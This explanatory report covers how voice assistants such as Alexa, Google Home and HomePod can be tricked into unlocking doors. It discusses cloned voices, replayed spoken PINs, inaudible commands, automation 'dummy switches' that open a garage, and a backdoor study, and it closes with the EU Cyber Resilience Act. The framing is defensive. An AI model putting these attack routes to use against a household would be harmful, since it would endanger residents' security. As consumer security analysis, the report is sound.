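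Google presents its version, Voice Match, mainly as a way to personalise the assistant. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, it lets the assistant recognise each person so it can provide their calendar updates, play their music and resume their films. Guests can still use the music account of the first person who enrolled. Turning off Voice Match also turns off "personal results", but the owner can turn these back on while Voice Match stays off.

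Google uses Voice Match to control access in some cases. The household's manager can let only recognised voices search the home's camera history, or open the search to guests and children. Apple describes its voice matching as a way to reduce false triggers by other people. The documented safeguards for doors are a PIN or the owner's phone, and none of the three companies treats a matching voice as enough.

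### What cloned voices change

Raising the threshold works against strangers because their voices tend to score lower than the owner's. A voice clone is built to score like the owner, so a threshold high enough to reject a good clone would also reject many of the owner's requests.

In the *SUAD* tabletop attack of 2025, imitations of owners' voices usually woke the six phones tested. This shows that a phone's wake-word check can accept an imitation delivered under difficult conditions. The result is not a precise measure of voice matching, because some failures may have had causes unrelated to the voice.

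Krčo and colleagues provided less direct evidence in 2026, without testing voice matching. Their backdoor responded more often to a person's real voice when they added cloned speech to the training data, so the clones must have carried some of the features that distinguish that voice.

No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often a cloned voice passes the checks on Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. The older evidence shows that voice matching should not be a lock's only protection, but not how likely an attack is to succeed on a current speaker.

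### Spoken codes and separate approval

*Why does a smart lock need a PIN in Google Home*, by the lock maker Tedee, explains the purpose of a PIN with an example. A caller leaves a message asking Google to unlock the door, the answering machine plays it aloud, and a smart speaker beside the telephone picks it up. A PIN of four to ten digits stops this caller, who doesn't know it. It would also stop most attacks sent to thousands of homes in a video, because each home has its own PIN.

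A PIN protects less well against someone who has been in or near the house, because the owner says it aloud and a visitor, a neighbour at an open window or a recording device can pick it up. With Alarm.com's phrasing, a single recording contains both the command and the code. If the smart speaker doesn't check whose voice it is, an attacker could replay the recording without learning the digits or cloning the owner's voice. A limit on wrong guesses would not help, because the recording contains the correct PIN.

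Schlage (2023) recommends changing the PIN regularly. An owner who changes it every 90 days and says it once a day gives an eavesdropper up to 90 chances to record each PIN. A PIN recorded on a random day would work for another 45 days on average. Changing the PIN after a guest or carer leaves would be more useful than waiting for a fixed date.

When unlocking a door through a HomePod requires approval on the owner's phone, by face, fingerprint or typed passcode, no secret is spoken aloud for an attacker to record. The attacker needs both a forged command and the owner's approval. The phone must show the action being approved, though, because SafeBreach got a "yes" from an owner who did not know what the question was.

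Apple's rule that an iPhone must be unlocked before Siri will open a door is weaker than this. An unlocked phone shows that somebody unlocked it earlier, but not that the owner wants the door open now. If a video plays a hidden command while the owner is using the phone, the phone is already unlocked, so the rule doesn't block the command. The request that a HomePod owner gets on their phone is safer because it comes after the spoken command and is about that command.

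A tap in an app can also replace a spoken code. In July 2026 Google offered "one-tap unlock" for some locks. The feature stores the lock's passcode on a particular phone, so the door is then only as secure as that phone.

Owners can weaken all these protections through automations. Schlage says that Alexa routines, Amazon's version of automations, can include unlocking. The HomePod owner who complained about the garage asked about "dummy switches". Siri would turn on a switch that appears harmless, which would trigger an automation that opens the garage. If this works, an attacker who learned the switch's name could open the garage by asking Siri to turn it on.

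### One household before and after three changes

In a hypothetical home, there is an Echo in the hall and a Google speaker in the living room. The owner has enabled voice unlocking on the Echo, and a former lodger has overheard the PIN. The Google speaker runs Gemini for Home, reads out the owner's calendar to anyone who asks and lets guests search the camera history.

The owner makes three changes:

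1. Turn off voice unlocking in the Alexa app.
2. Restrict camera searches to recognised voices.
3. Turn off personal results on the Google speaker.

| Forged command | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the front door | Works with the overheard PIN | Fails |
| Ask what the cameras saw today | Works in any voice | Needs the owner's voice or a good imitation |
| Read out appointments | Works in any voice | Fails |
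| Open the blinds | Works in any voice | Works in any voice |
| Change the heating or lights | Works in any voice | Works in any voice |

The first change matters most if the lodger wants to get in, because the other commands only give information or cause a nuisance. The camera and calendar commands could still help a burglar find out when the house is empty, but the speaker answers aloud, so the burglar would need to be within earshot or have a microphone there. The blinds remain exposed because none of the three settings affects them. The owner could remove them from Google Home, but would then have to control them by hand.

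Each change also makes the assistant less useful to the people who live there. A wheelchair user may rely on voice unlocking to let in a carer without leaving bed. A blind person may use the speaker to check appointments. Approval on a phone is little help to someone who can't hold or see a phone, and voice matching may reject a person whose speech changes with tiredness or illness.

A carer doesn't always need the owner to speak, however. For compatible locks, Google's Home app can create a guest passcode that works only on chosen dates. *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) announced keyless entry as another option in November 2026. For someone who can use the lock only by voice, the best compromise may be to keep the spoken PIN and change it whenever someone who has heard it no longer needs access.

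Some people will reject even a small inconvenience. Fisherofmen58 (2024), in *why do I need to authenticate on my iPhone*, complained about having to approve a HomePod's request on a phone just to add an item to a shopping list, but accepted that the same check might make sense for a door. Asking for approval only when an action could cause serious harm would avoid much of this annoyance and make owners less likely to approve requests out of habit.

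### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, in October 2024. It sets security rules for connected products and software sold in the EU. According to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, most products fall into a default category, and their makers can assess them without an outside body.

The Act puts home assistants and smart locks in a stricter category, class I of "important products". Annex III, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as entry 16 and home products with security functions, including smart door locks, cameras and alarms, as entry 17. The European Union (2024) says important consumer products need stricter assessment because they could harm users' health, security or safety.

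*Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/2392* (2025) gives technical descriptions of these categories. Classification depends on a product's core function, according to JD Supra's *New EU Regulation Clarifies Cybersecurity Rules for IoT Devices*. A smart speaker built around Alexa easily fits the assistant category, but a phone does not fit merely because it includes Siri, since its core function is broader.

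According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, mandatory vulnerability reporting starts on 11 September 2026 and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

The reporting duty is already in force, and it covers products sold before the Act applies in full. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also report severe security incidents. A laboratory demonstration like DolphinAttack would not by itself trigger the duty, because no attacker has used it against customers. Real attacks could go unreported if the manufacturer never learns of them.

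From December 2027, manufacturers of new products will have to assess security risks, protect against unauthorised access, provide secure default settings and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Keeping voice unlocking off until the owner enables it fits the duty on default settings. Most of these requirements will not apply to speakers already sold by then unless the maker substantially modifies them. A major change to an old speaker's assistant might count, depending on how it affects the product's purpose and risks.

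Neither the Act nor the Commission's product descriptions set a test for ultrasound, lasers or adversarial audio. A harmonised standard, a technical document that manufacturers can follow to show that they meet the law, could include such a test, but no standard in force under the Act appears to do so.

The lack of a standard may leave an outside assessor to decide whether a speaker's protection against unauthorised access must cover commands that people cannot hear. A class I manufacturer can assess its own product only if it fully applies a harmonised standard or another recognised specification or certificate that covers the requirements. Researchers have published attacks using inaudible commands since 2017, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.
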